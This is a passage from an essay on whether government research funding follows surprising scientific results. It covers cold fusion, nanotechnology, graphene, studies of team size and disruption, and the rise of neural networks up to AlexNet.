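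Utah's legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion on 7 April, 15 days after the press conference. Later that month the university's president asked Congress for $25 million more, arguing in part that Japan might otherwise develop it first, but Congress gave nothing. The US Energy Department asked a panel of scientists to investigate, and in November the panel reported that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. It opposed any special programme or research centre but was open to modest support for well-designed experiments through the normal channels.

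A Utah state council released most of the $5 million that summer, after the failures at Caltech and Harwell. The National Cold Fusion Institute opened in August 1989 and closed within two years, when the money ran out. Pons and Fleischmann moved to a laboratory in France funded by Toyota's research arm, and Japan's trade ministry spent around $20 million on cold fusion between 1992 and 1997. Neither effort produced a device that other laboratories could get to work.

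This was a false alarm that cost the public fairly little money. Trying to replicate a result takes longer than announcing it, so a government that pays within days is relying on the group's reputation. Utah had local reasons to take that risk, since the university owned the patent rights and the state hoped for an industry. The federal government had no such stake, already employed people who could judge the claim, and spent a few months doing so. If the result had been correct, the wait would have done very little harm.

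The federal government never completely ruled out funding cold fusion. A second Energy Department review, in 2004, reached much the same conclusion as the first. But in February 2023 ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, gave $10 million, about 2% of its budget that year, to eight projects to test whether low-energy nuclear reactions, as cold fusion was by then called, were real. The recipients included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Governments can therefore afford to fund an unlikely idea without believing in it, but this money came after a long wait of 34 years and went to researchers outside the original group.

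### Molecular nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by bonding atoms together in exact positions. That year he co-founded the Foresight Institute, a small, independent non-profit that promoted the idea with money from donors. Nobody had built an assembler or a convincing part of one, so the group had no demonstration to support the proposal. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* set out the engineering in detail, but the work was still theoretical.

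Many chemists ignored the idea or disliked it. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, suggests that Drexler's supporters made this worse by seeking a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and by being dismissive of the scientists whose support they most needed. Those scientists then worked to keep Drexler's supporters out. Muehlhauser is very uncertain how much difference this made, and notes that doubts about whether assemblers were feasible might explain everything.

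Meanwhile, others were producing experimental results at the same tiny scale. Researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and Sumio Iijima described carbon nanotubes in 1991. The US had no dedicated funding for this work, so researchers applied to existing programmes. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007) traces the creation of dedicated funding to a group of federal officials, among them Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation, and to post-Cold War worries about keeping America's lead in science. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January 2000. Congress approved $465 million that autumn and about $600 million the year after, and in 2003 it passed an act providing for $3.7 billion over four years.

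Almost none of this went to assemblers. Muehlhauser writes that the initiative, which he dates to 2003, the year of the act, largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Adam Marblestone, then a scientist at MIT, gave a similar account in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014). He thought the vision of molecular manufacturing had helped inspire the initiative, which then mostly funded small improvements within existing disciplines, such as new kinds of nanoparticle. He added that he was not an expert on the history.

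The definition of nanotechnology did much to determine which research was funded. For Drexler, it meant building things with atomic precision. The initiative defined it mainly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Much ordinary chemistry, physics and materials science already took place at that scale, so researchers in those fields could apply with their existing projects. Research on assemblers had no prepared laboratories, established reviewers or results to build on. Roughly two dozen government-backed centres then received a disproportionate share of the money, according to *Nano-Bio-Genesis*, and everyone else competed for the rest.

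This is a clear case of displacement, but whether it was a mistake depends on whether assemblers could work. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, thought they couldn't, and gave two reasons in a 2001 article. A machine that controlled a chemical reaction atom by atom would need to manage several atoms at once in a space about a nanometre wide, and its "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off. When he and Drexler debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley added that enzymes, which control chemical reactions precisely in living things, work in water, and that this limits what they can make. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

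Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would press a reactive molecule against the right spot on the workpiece to cause an ordinary chemical reaction there. Cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins from coded instructions, so programmable construction at this scale was possible. In 2004 he argued that the bold version of nanotechnology had made the word famous, and that specialists had then stretched the word to cover their own work. He said the resulting coalition had reason to reject the bold version because public fear of it could threaten their funding.

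Drexler was right that Smalley's fingers were a poor description of his proposal. But the ribosome shows only that some molecular machines can build some molecules, and Drexler wanted much stiffer machines that would work without water on much harder materials. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. That seems the right response to both sides' me-too claims for funding. Nanoparticle research could meet that standard, unlike work on assemblers.

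Smalley benefited from the programme's growth. He spoke in September 2004 when the National Cancer Institute launched a five-year, $144 million nanotechnology effort. He could still have been right about the chemistry, but Drexler would have struggled to find a neutral judge among the people whose budgets the initiative had enlarged.

### Graphene

Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov led a small physics group at the University of Manchester, funded by ordinary research grants. Geim encouraged the group to spend some time on speculative side projects, one of which was to make a piece of graphite as thin as they could. They peeled it repeatedly with adhesive tape and pressed the flakes onto an oxidised silicon wafer, on which even a layer one atom thick is visible under an ordinary microscope. In October 2004, they and colleagues in Manchester and Russia published measurements of how these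 very thin films conducted electricity. Physicists had studied the single layer, called graphene, in theory since the 1940s, and many doubted that it could exist as a stable separate sheet.

Other laboratories could make graphene with little more than graphite and tape. By November 2005 a group at Columbia University had confirmed some of its strange electrical behaviour in a paper published alongside one from Manchester. Within a few years researchers were writing thousands of papers a year about graphene. Normal grants funded this work. Geim and Novoselov won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2010.

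A year after the prize and seven years after the paper, the British chancellor, George Osborne, promised £50 million to turn graphene research into products. Most of this went to the National Graphene Institute in Manchester, which opened in 2015 and cost £61 million, including £23 million of European money. In January 2013 the European Commission chose graphene as the subject of one of its two "flagship" research programmes, which were to receive up to €1 billion each over ten years from the Commission, member states and other partners. Chalmers University in Sweden led the graphene programme, and Manchester was one of many members.

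The British decision owed more to the discovery than the Commission's did. Osborne's £50 million had no obvious purpose without graphene, and there is no way to tell what the Treasury would otherwise have done with it. The Commission had been planning flagships since 2009, before the Nobel Prize, and graphene won a competition that also included proposals on robots and medical data. Without graphene, the money would probably have gone to another finalist, so the flagship is a clearer case of redirected funding than the British institute.

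Of the five groups, Manchester's did best. It kept its approach, staff and independence, and got a building. The state also took the least risk on it, because by 2011 thousands of researchers and a Nobel committee had already checked its results.

### Delays and recipients

| Case | Result | First dedicated state money | Delay | Main recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wright brothers | December 1903 | US Army contract, February 1908 | 4 years | The Wrights; later Curtiss as well |
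| Superconductivity | September 1986 | US initiative, July 1987 | 10 months | US government laboratories, defence research, universities |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | Utah, April 1989 | 15 days | An institute at the group's own university |
| Nanotechnology | 1986 (a book) | US initiative, January 2000 | About 14 years | Chemistry, physics and materials science |
| Graphene | October 2004 | UK institute, October 2011 | 7 years | Manchester; then a European consortium |

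The result that received funding fastest was the only experimental one that other laboratories could not reproduce. A government that acts before a result has been confirmed will back more mistakes, so some cases like this are to be expected, but a single case can't show how often they happen.

The discoverers benefited in three cases, and each time the first public money came from their own government: the US Army for the Wrights, Utah for Pons and Fleischmann, and Britain for the Manchester group. The American superconductivity programme responded to a discovery made in Switzerland but funded work in the United States. Drexler, the only one of the five with no experiment to show, was American but got little from the American programme in his subject, so nationality was clearly not enough to secure substantial funding.

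### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these five stories because something happened afterwards. If a small group published a surprising result, got no response and disbanded, it would leave a paper or two and perhaps a rejected grant application, which historians rarely have a reason to look for. Because of this survivorship bias, anyone who judges from well-known cases will overestimate how often surprising results lead to change.

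A made-up example shows how much histories can overstate how often governments respond. Suppose 1,000 small groups announce surprising results, 100 of which are correct. If governments fund the subject after 30% of the correct results and 2% of the wrong ones, they fund 30 + 18 = 48 cases, or about 5%. If historians then write about half of those 48 cases but only 2% of the other 952, their books will cover 24 funded cases and about 19 unfunded ones. A reader would conclude that governments respond more than half the time, when the true figure is about 5%.

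The Army's 1908 airplane competition gives a glimpse of the missing cases. Three of the 41 proposals met the terms, including the Wright brothers'. J. F. Scott of Chicago bid $1,000 but had only the $100 deposit, and he asked the Army to release him from the contract. Augustus Herring brought an engine and the middle section of a small biplane to Fort Myer and never delivered the rest. The other 38 bidders hardly appear in the histories. The bidders had made offers rather than discoveries, so they aren't a sample of surprising results, but the Army's list is useful because it was made before anyone knew who would succeed.

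Famous failures are also unusual. Cold fusion involved a press conference, a claim worthy of a Nobel Prize and a quarrel between disciplines. Most wrong results fade away without a federal panel, so cold fusion probably exaggerates how much public money and attention a mistake attracts. Even careful researchers depend on the sources that survive, and Muehlhauser says he chose his case studies partly because good sources seemed to be available. *After the Breakthrough* describes the related difficulty of distinguishing a unique event from lasting developments that support a general conclusion. Superconductivity in 1987 may have been too unusual to be a guide to other cases.

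A fair sample would start from a list made by someone who didn't know the outcomes. It could be every paper in certain journals and years that referees described at the time as surprising, or every proposal an agency received on a given subject, including those it rejected. The list would also have to include surprising results from large laboratories. Otherwise researchers could find that money often follows surprises and wrongly attribute this to the groups being small.

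The researchers would also need to follow every case for the same length of time, and for long enough. With a ten-year limit, they would record Drexler's book as having had no effect on government funding. A twenty-year limit would include the initiative, but they would then have to work out how much of it was his doing. For each case they would also need the budget plans from before the result, and a record of who took up the work and who was paid.

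The sample would have to be large. If governments respond to one surprising result in twenty, a study of 20 cases has a 36% chance of finding no response at all. With 200 cases, the estimate would usually fall between 2% and 8%, which is precise enough to rule out the claim that governments usually respond, but not to compare one field with another. Funding agencies are in the best position to do such a study because they have records of the groups they rejected, but they usually treat those records as confidential.

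## Do small teams and outsiders change a field's direction?

Databases of papers, patents and grants are less prone to survivorship bias than famous stories are. The best-known result from them is that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. Wu, Wang and Evans reported this in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), using more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019 that covered more than 65 million.

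### The disruption index

Wu and colleagues used a measure that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had proposed. The idea is that if a paper replaces the work it built on, later researchers will cite the paper and stop citing the earlier work. The formula is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

- nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list.
- nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works.
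- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper.

If 60 later papers cite the new paper but none of its sources, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the sources, then D = (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites the new paper but none of its sources.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A single author was as likely as a five-person team to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes, so unusual people preferring to work alone can't be the whole explanation.

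The same data offer some support for the idea that mainstream researchers take up small groups' work. Successful papers by small teams often became the basis for later successes by large ones, though usually after a long delay. Government funding looks less promising, since small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be conservative, applicants may write proposals to suit them, or funded teams may feel bound to their original plans. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Wu's colleague James Evans advised funders to act more like venture capitalists by backing many small, mostly disconnected efforts and expecting most to fail.

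### Is the small-team advantage real?

Researchers generally agree that the index falls as teams grow, and *SciSciNet*, a public database for research on science, reproduces the pattern with 48.6 million publications. They still dispute whether the index measures disruption or citation habits.

Missing data are part of the problem. If a database has no references for a paper, nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as long as somebody cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argued that such papers explain a widely reported decline in disruption. The researchers who had reported the decline replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that it persists without these papers, including on four alternative measures.

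A long reference list can also lower the score. Suppose the paper in the example had cited one more work, a popular textbook that 900 other papers also cite. If nothing else changed, nₖ would rise from 20 to 920 and D would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, although the paper would be just as influential. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA cites six works and scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, with more than 200 authors, cites 452 and scores −0.017. When Petersen and colleagues took reference lists into account in an analysis of 7.8 million articles, they found that team size made very little difference to the score, and that the effect turned positive for teams of eight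 or more.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that this analysis covered too few years of citations. They reproduced the positive effect of team size on disruption using five years of citations, but it became negative again with ten years or more. They think small teams' papers need that long to be recognised.

In October 2026, Huang and Xie tried a more drastic correction in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted two years of citations or thirty. They also proposed a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams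 of ten or more. It ranks a Nobel-winning paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that almost everything important counts as disruptive on the new measure. One of their examples is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms soon after another group had done it with rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index, which fits work that extended somebody else's discovery, but +0.61 on the new measure. On the new measure, a paper can score below zero against a reference only if more than half of the papers citing the paper also cite that reference, and an obscure reference doesn't have enough citations for this. A long list of obscure references therefore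 raises the paper's average score. Among papers with equally long reference lists, those by larger teams were still more likely to be in the most developmental 5% on the original index.

This reply is good evidence that large teams produce more strongly developmental work, but it doesn't test whether small teams still produce more of the highly disruptive work once reference lists are equal. Huang and Xie's deletions don't settle the question either, because they also change which earlier works a paper appears to build on. For now, the claim about large teams looks more secure than the claim about small ones.

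### When a leading scientist dies

The disruption index measures citations, not the movement of people or money. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the movement of both. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared 3,076 of their subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist had not died. They defined the subfields by papers' content, so the boundaries didn't depend on who cited or worked with whom.

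The table gives the changes after the death, relative to the comparison subfields. Collaborators are people who had written a paper with the dead scientist.

| | Papers | NIH awards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborators | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| Total | +5.2% | +4.7% |

Neither change in the total is clearly different from zero. The subfields stayed roughly the same size while the work and the grants behind it passed to different people, which is close to redirection rather than growth. The grant figures may overstate how much funders changed course, though, because Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant whenever a paper in the subfield acknowledged it. A newcomer who arrived with an existing grant would raise the count even if no official had decided to move money.

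Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on literature from outside it. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations.

The leading scientists don't seem to have used official positions to exclude outsiders. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. The influx was largest where the dead scientist had been especially eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders came where the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to grants or journals.

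The outsiders whose backgrounds the study could trace worked at US medical schools or had NIH funding, so most of these outsiders were unlike the groups Goertzel had in mind. Their opportunity also came from a death rather than from a surprising result of their own. Using the disruption index, Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers' work brought new ideas into the subfield without necessarily displacing the old ones.

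### When a topic wins a prize

A scientific prize publicly endorses a line of work, which makes it closer to what a Sputnik moment is supposed to be. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) linked 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007 to 11,539 topics. It matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate in the ten years before the prize. Ten years after it, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched ones. They had 37% more new entrants, nearly half of whom were publishing for the first time, and 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists.

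Jin and colleagues also come closest to asking whether public money arrives before or after a breakthrough. Among the 2,853 topics that had NIH grants, they found that NIH funding was the same before and after the prize. Prizes usually come some years after the work they honour, so NIH could already have responded to the original result. But before the prize, these topics had no more NIH funding than the matched topics, and perhaps slightly less. In this sample, researchers moved into a topic in large numbers without any sign that public money had led or followed them. Britain's graphene institute, which the government announced a year after the Nobel Prize, may be an exception that people remember because it is unusual.

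The study can't show that the prizes caused the growth. Prize committees may be good at choosing topics that are about to grow for other reasons, and matching topics on past growth wouldn't reveal this. Jin and colleagues also linked prizes to topics loosely, counting any topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers.

### Very large fields

A field's size may affect how easily new ideas spread through it. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured the correlation between the rankings of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, where 1 means the order stayed the same. The correlation was about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

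Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on papers they already know, and that when too many new ideas appear at once, none can build up attention. This would make a large field hard to redirect. They also found that 8.8% of new papers had very high disruption scores in fields of the smaller size, compared with 0.6% in fields of the larger size, but that comparison has the same weakness as the argument about teams. Their finding that the most-cited lists are stable doesn't depend on the disruption index. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out other causes, though field size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time.

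The few papers that became highly cited in the largest fields did so quickly. Successful papers took a median of nine years to enter the 0.1% most cited in a field with 1,000 papers a year, compared with less than one year in a field with 100,000. This disadvantages the slowly recognized work that Wu and colleagues associate with small teams. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests that tools which a single researcher or small laboratory can check may still spread fast, and gives the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning (neural networks with many layers) as examples. AI is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, so a small AI group probably needs a result that people can verify and use almost immediately.

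### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a leading US medical school. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 reviewers, who scored 15 each without knowing who had written them. They measured novelty by whether a proposal used medical keywords together that earlier papers had not combined. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so choosing closer specialists might not help an unusual idea.

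The reviewers didn't know who the applicants were, so prestige can't explain the result. The low scores may still have been right, since many novel proposals are bad and nobody observed what all 150 would have produced with funding.

*Bias against novelty in science* (Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, 2017) examined research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. It classed a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers had more variable results than ordinary ones and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. They were less likely to be among the most cited papers in the first few years but more likely to be in the top 1% most cited in the long run. Much of the extra recognition came from other fields.

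An agency that judged these papers by early citations would therefore have undervalued some of the best of them. A small group with an unusual approach could be right and still look like a poor investment when its first grant comes up for renewal. The study doesn't show that agencies should fund every novel proposal, though, because the papers' results did vary and it includes only published work.

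### What it costs to move scientists

An agency that decides to back a new topic still has to persuade researchers to work on it. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied calls for proposals in which the NIH named the topic in advance. The further the topic was from a scientist's previous work, the more the scientist would have to change to pursue it. Myers estimated how much money it takes to make that change worthwhile by looking at who applied and accounting for how competition affected each scientist's chances.

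Scientists are expensive to redirect. In LSE's *scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that changing a scientist's research by 30% would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a fairly small change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

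At $4 million each, a $400 million programme would shift the research of 100 scientists by 30%. The roughly $95 million that the US government spent on high-temperature superconductivity in 1988 would have shifted about 24, or perhaps 50 after allowing for inflation. Far more scientists than that changed topic, many of them before the government announced anything. Costs may well differ between medical research and physics, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the discovery attracted most of them.

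The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants were more productive, and that this may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

Even when researchers accept the funding, their work may change less than their proposals do. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) used software to classify the descriptions of about 26,500 health projects funded by the European Union and the NIH since 2008. The EU's collaborative health programmes, which set their topics in advance, moved markedly towards diagnosis, public health and health systems. Two types of NIH grant for which scientists mostly propose their own topics changed less and continued to fund mainly basic biomedical research.

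The papers from the EU projects changed less than the project descriptions, and basic research remained central to them. Applicants may have described much the same work in the language of the call for proposals, as some cancer researchers probably did when oncogenes became fashionable. Basic research may also produce more papers per project than work on health systems. In either case, a new budget heading is weak evidence that scientists have changed what they do. But Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues studied changes in policy, so their results don't show how a funder would respond to a breakthrough.

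### Small teams, independent groups and AI

Hardly any of this research distinguishes small groups from independent ones. The disruption studies define a team as the authors listed on a paper. By that standard, Bednorz and Müller at IBM were a small team, and so are two employees of a frontier lab who have thousands of colleagues and enormous computing power behind them. The 33 people Goertzel wanted to hire for OpenCog would count as a large team if they all co-authored a paper. A study of small independent groups would need data on who employed the authors, what the work cost and who chose the topic, and citation databases contain little of this.

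The data also cover AI poorly. Wu and colleagues found that engineering and computing were the only consistent exceptions to their pattern, which they attributed to their database covering journal articles when those fields publish mainly at conferences. The studies by Azoulay, Boudreau and Myers and the funding figures from Jin and colleagues all concern biomedicine. One public agency dominates that field in the United States, whereas private companies pay for most of the largest AI projects. Biomedical researchers can also often change topic without new computing facilities, which AI researchers may need.

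There is also no agreed way to identify a breakthrough. Schneider and Costas (2015), in *Identifying potential 'breakthrough' publications using refined citation analyses*, settled for very highly cited papers that influenced several fields and weren't just following another famous paper. They note that a real breakthrough may be spread over several papers, some of them not highly cited. In AI, a breakthrough may also appear first as a product or a set of open weights, which citation counts could miss for months. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* lists as open questions whether a team's size affects its chance of succeeding in a new field and how best to make such a field grow.

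## How did neural networks move from the margin to the mainstream?

Neural networks attracted military funding in the late 1950s, lost it in the 1960s, came back in the 1980s and fell out of favour again in the 1990s. In 2012, three people at the University of Toronto used one to win an image-recognition contest, and most of their competitors had copied the method by the following year. Governments had funded neural network research well before this win, so it's hard to say how much it affected public funding.

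### The perceptron dispute

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, began developing the perceptron, an early neural network for recognising images, in 1957. Its hardware version had 400 light sensors and electric motors that adjusted its weights as it learned, according to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI. In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules for reasoning with symbols. The US Office of Naval Research funded the perceptron, and in 1958 newspapers predicted that within about a year a machine would be able to perceive its surroundings.

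Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading symbolic researchers at MIT, published a mathematical critique, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. One of their targets was easy to state. Suppose a unit with two on–off inputs should fire when exactly one of them is on. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and fires if the sum is above a threshold t. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must fire when only the first is on, so w₁ > t, and when only the second is on, so w₂ > t. But then

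w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t

and the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this.

A second layer solves the problem of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third fires when the first does and the second doesn't. Researchers knew this in the 1960s but had no efficient way to train the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that adding layers would be unproductive, and invited others to test it.

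Neural network researchers were already struggling for funding before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, so the dates don't fit well with the popular story that the book cut off the money. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding around 1966 and moved to symbolic AI and robotics. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow had already turned to adaptive antennas. Frank Rosenblatt continued his neural network research, but Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. Denicoff's office could offer him perhaps $40,000 or $50,000, while DARPA could spend millions and preferred symbolic AI. Growth in US research funding had also slowed from about 1965, and Congress then required military research to show a direct military use.

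The publication date doesn't entirely clear Minsky and Papert of blame, because many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. They also admitted that they had wanted to stop money and effort going into neural networks. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, call their book partially responsible for the decline in funding, which seems right. The book probably did more to discourage a return to neural networks than to cause the original loss of funding.

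Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the belief that *Perceptrons* had disproved neural networks grew out of symbolic AI's success in establishing itself. Symbolic researchers had the institutions and the money, and an apparent proof that neural networks were hopeless helped to justify both. After neural networks revived in the 1980s, their supporters rewrote the history. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Papert complains that the standard version casts him in a romantic story with "fairytale resonances".

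### The 1980s revival

The missing training method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation. Others had worked out versions of it earlier. The method calculates how much each weight contributed to the error by multiplying rates of change backwards through the network:

effect of a weight on the error = (effect on its unit) × (effect of that unit on the output) × (effect of the output on the error)

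For example, a tiny increase in a weight might raise its unit's activity by twice as much. If the output then rises by half the change in the unit, and the error falls by three times the change in the output, the error falls by 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 times the change in the weight, so the computer raises that weight slightly. When a weight affects the output through several routes, the computer adds up the effects along all of them. This method needs units whose output changes smoothly. The perceptron's units were all-or-nothing, so a small change in the right direction had no visible effect until a unit switched.

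In the summer of 1987 Jasper Lupo, an official at DARPA, asked for position papers on neural networks and received almost 300. DARPA then commissioned a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. Lupo gives his reasons in the foreword to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989): almost 2,000 people had attended a meeting in San Diego, the armed services were starting their own projects, and Europe and Japan were promoting national programmes. Enthusiasm and foreign competition seem to have mattered more than any one demonstration.

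The study's participants were more sceptical than one might expect, given that Widrow, who had returned to neural networks, directed it and its panels included many of the field's leading supporters. Widrow warned that hype was damaging the field, and that researchers had to show neural networks solving important problems better than other methods. The physicist Richard Feynman asked what good neural networks were, how anybody knew, and how well the alternatives worked, and the participants kept returning to these questions.

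Popular Science's *From the archives* reports that the study recommended $400 million over eight years, or $50 million a year. DARPA started with $33 million. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that this would cover 17 months, or about $23 million a year, though another account gives 28 months, or $14 million a year. Both rates were well below the recommendation, but the sum was substantial for a field that DARPA had largely ignored for two decades.

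The programme eventually ran for eight years. According to Alspector and Dietterich, neural networks clearly outperformed other methods in its tests on speech, sonar and the recognition of military targets. (Joshua Alspector had sat on one of the study's panels.) The research also contributed to the theory behind support vector machines, a learning method that soon became more popular than neural networks.

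### The lean years and CIFAR

A support vector machine separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem is convex, so a computer that keeps making small improvements will reach the best solution. Neural network training is generally not convex, and the same method may stop at a solution that small changes can't improve, even though a better one exists. Support vector machines also did very well on the small datasets of the time, so researchers had both mathematical and practical reasons to prefer them.

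Cardon and colleagues date the worst period for neural networks to 1995–2007, when conferences rejected papers on them and institutions rarely supported the work. One computer vision researcher told them that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work. When Yann LeCun, who had built networks that read handwritten postcodes, visited this researcher's laboratory, people had to make an effort to have lunch with him.

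Their publication data make the period look less bleak. Neural networks overtook symbolic AI in citations in the mid-1990s, just as the lean years began. This was partly because symbolic AI had collapsed, and partly because the comparison leaves out support vector machines, which were now the main competition. Although neural networks had lost status among machine-learning researchers, banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques.

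In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, with Hinton as director. Its members included LeCun, by then at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, as well as neuroscientists, biologists, physicists, engineers and psychologists. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun later shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize (Farrow, 2019, *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*).

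CIFAR gets most of its programme funding from Canada's federal and provincial governments and commits it for five years at a time, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. CIFAR mainly pays for researchers in different places to meet and exchange work, not for whole laboratories, so Hinton's programme probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year rather than millions. The group was small and its papers kept being rejected, so regular meetings with people who took the work seriously may have helped it more than the amount of funding suggests.

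The group also organised its own meeting after the main machine-learning conference turned it down in 2007. In a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that a mathematical guarantee was a poor reason to choose a method that performed worse. He still needed a test that researchers who favoured methods with such guarantees would accept.

### AlexNet

That test came from computer vision. Li Fei-Fei, then at Princeton University, began building ImageNet, a collection that grew to more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories, labelled by people hired online. The project strained her research budget and attracted little attention when she released it in 2009, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. An annual ImageNet contest began in 2010. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million pictures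 in 1,000 categories, then ran it on pictures whose labels only the organisers had. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's graduate students, entered the 2012 contest with him. Their network, now called AlexNet, had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. It was a convolutional network, the type LeCun had used to read postcodes. Such a network slides small filters across the image, so it can use the same weights to find an edge in any position. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covered 11 × 11 pixels in three colours and had 363 weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of the 224 × 224 input would have needed about 150,000.

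Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which computer gamers could buy for about $500 each. Graphics cards do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. He divided the network between two cards because it didn't fit in the memory of one. To stop the network from memorising its training pictures, the team made altered copies of them and switched off random units during training.

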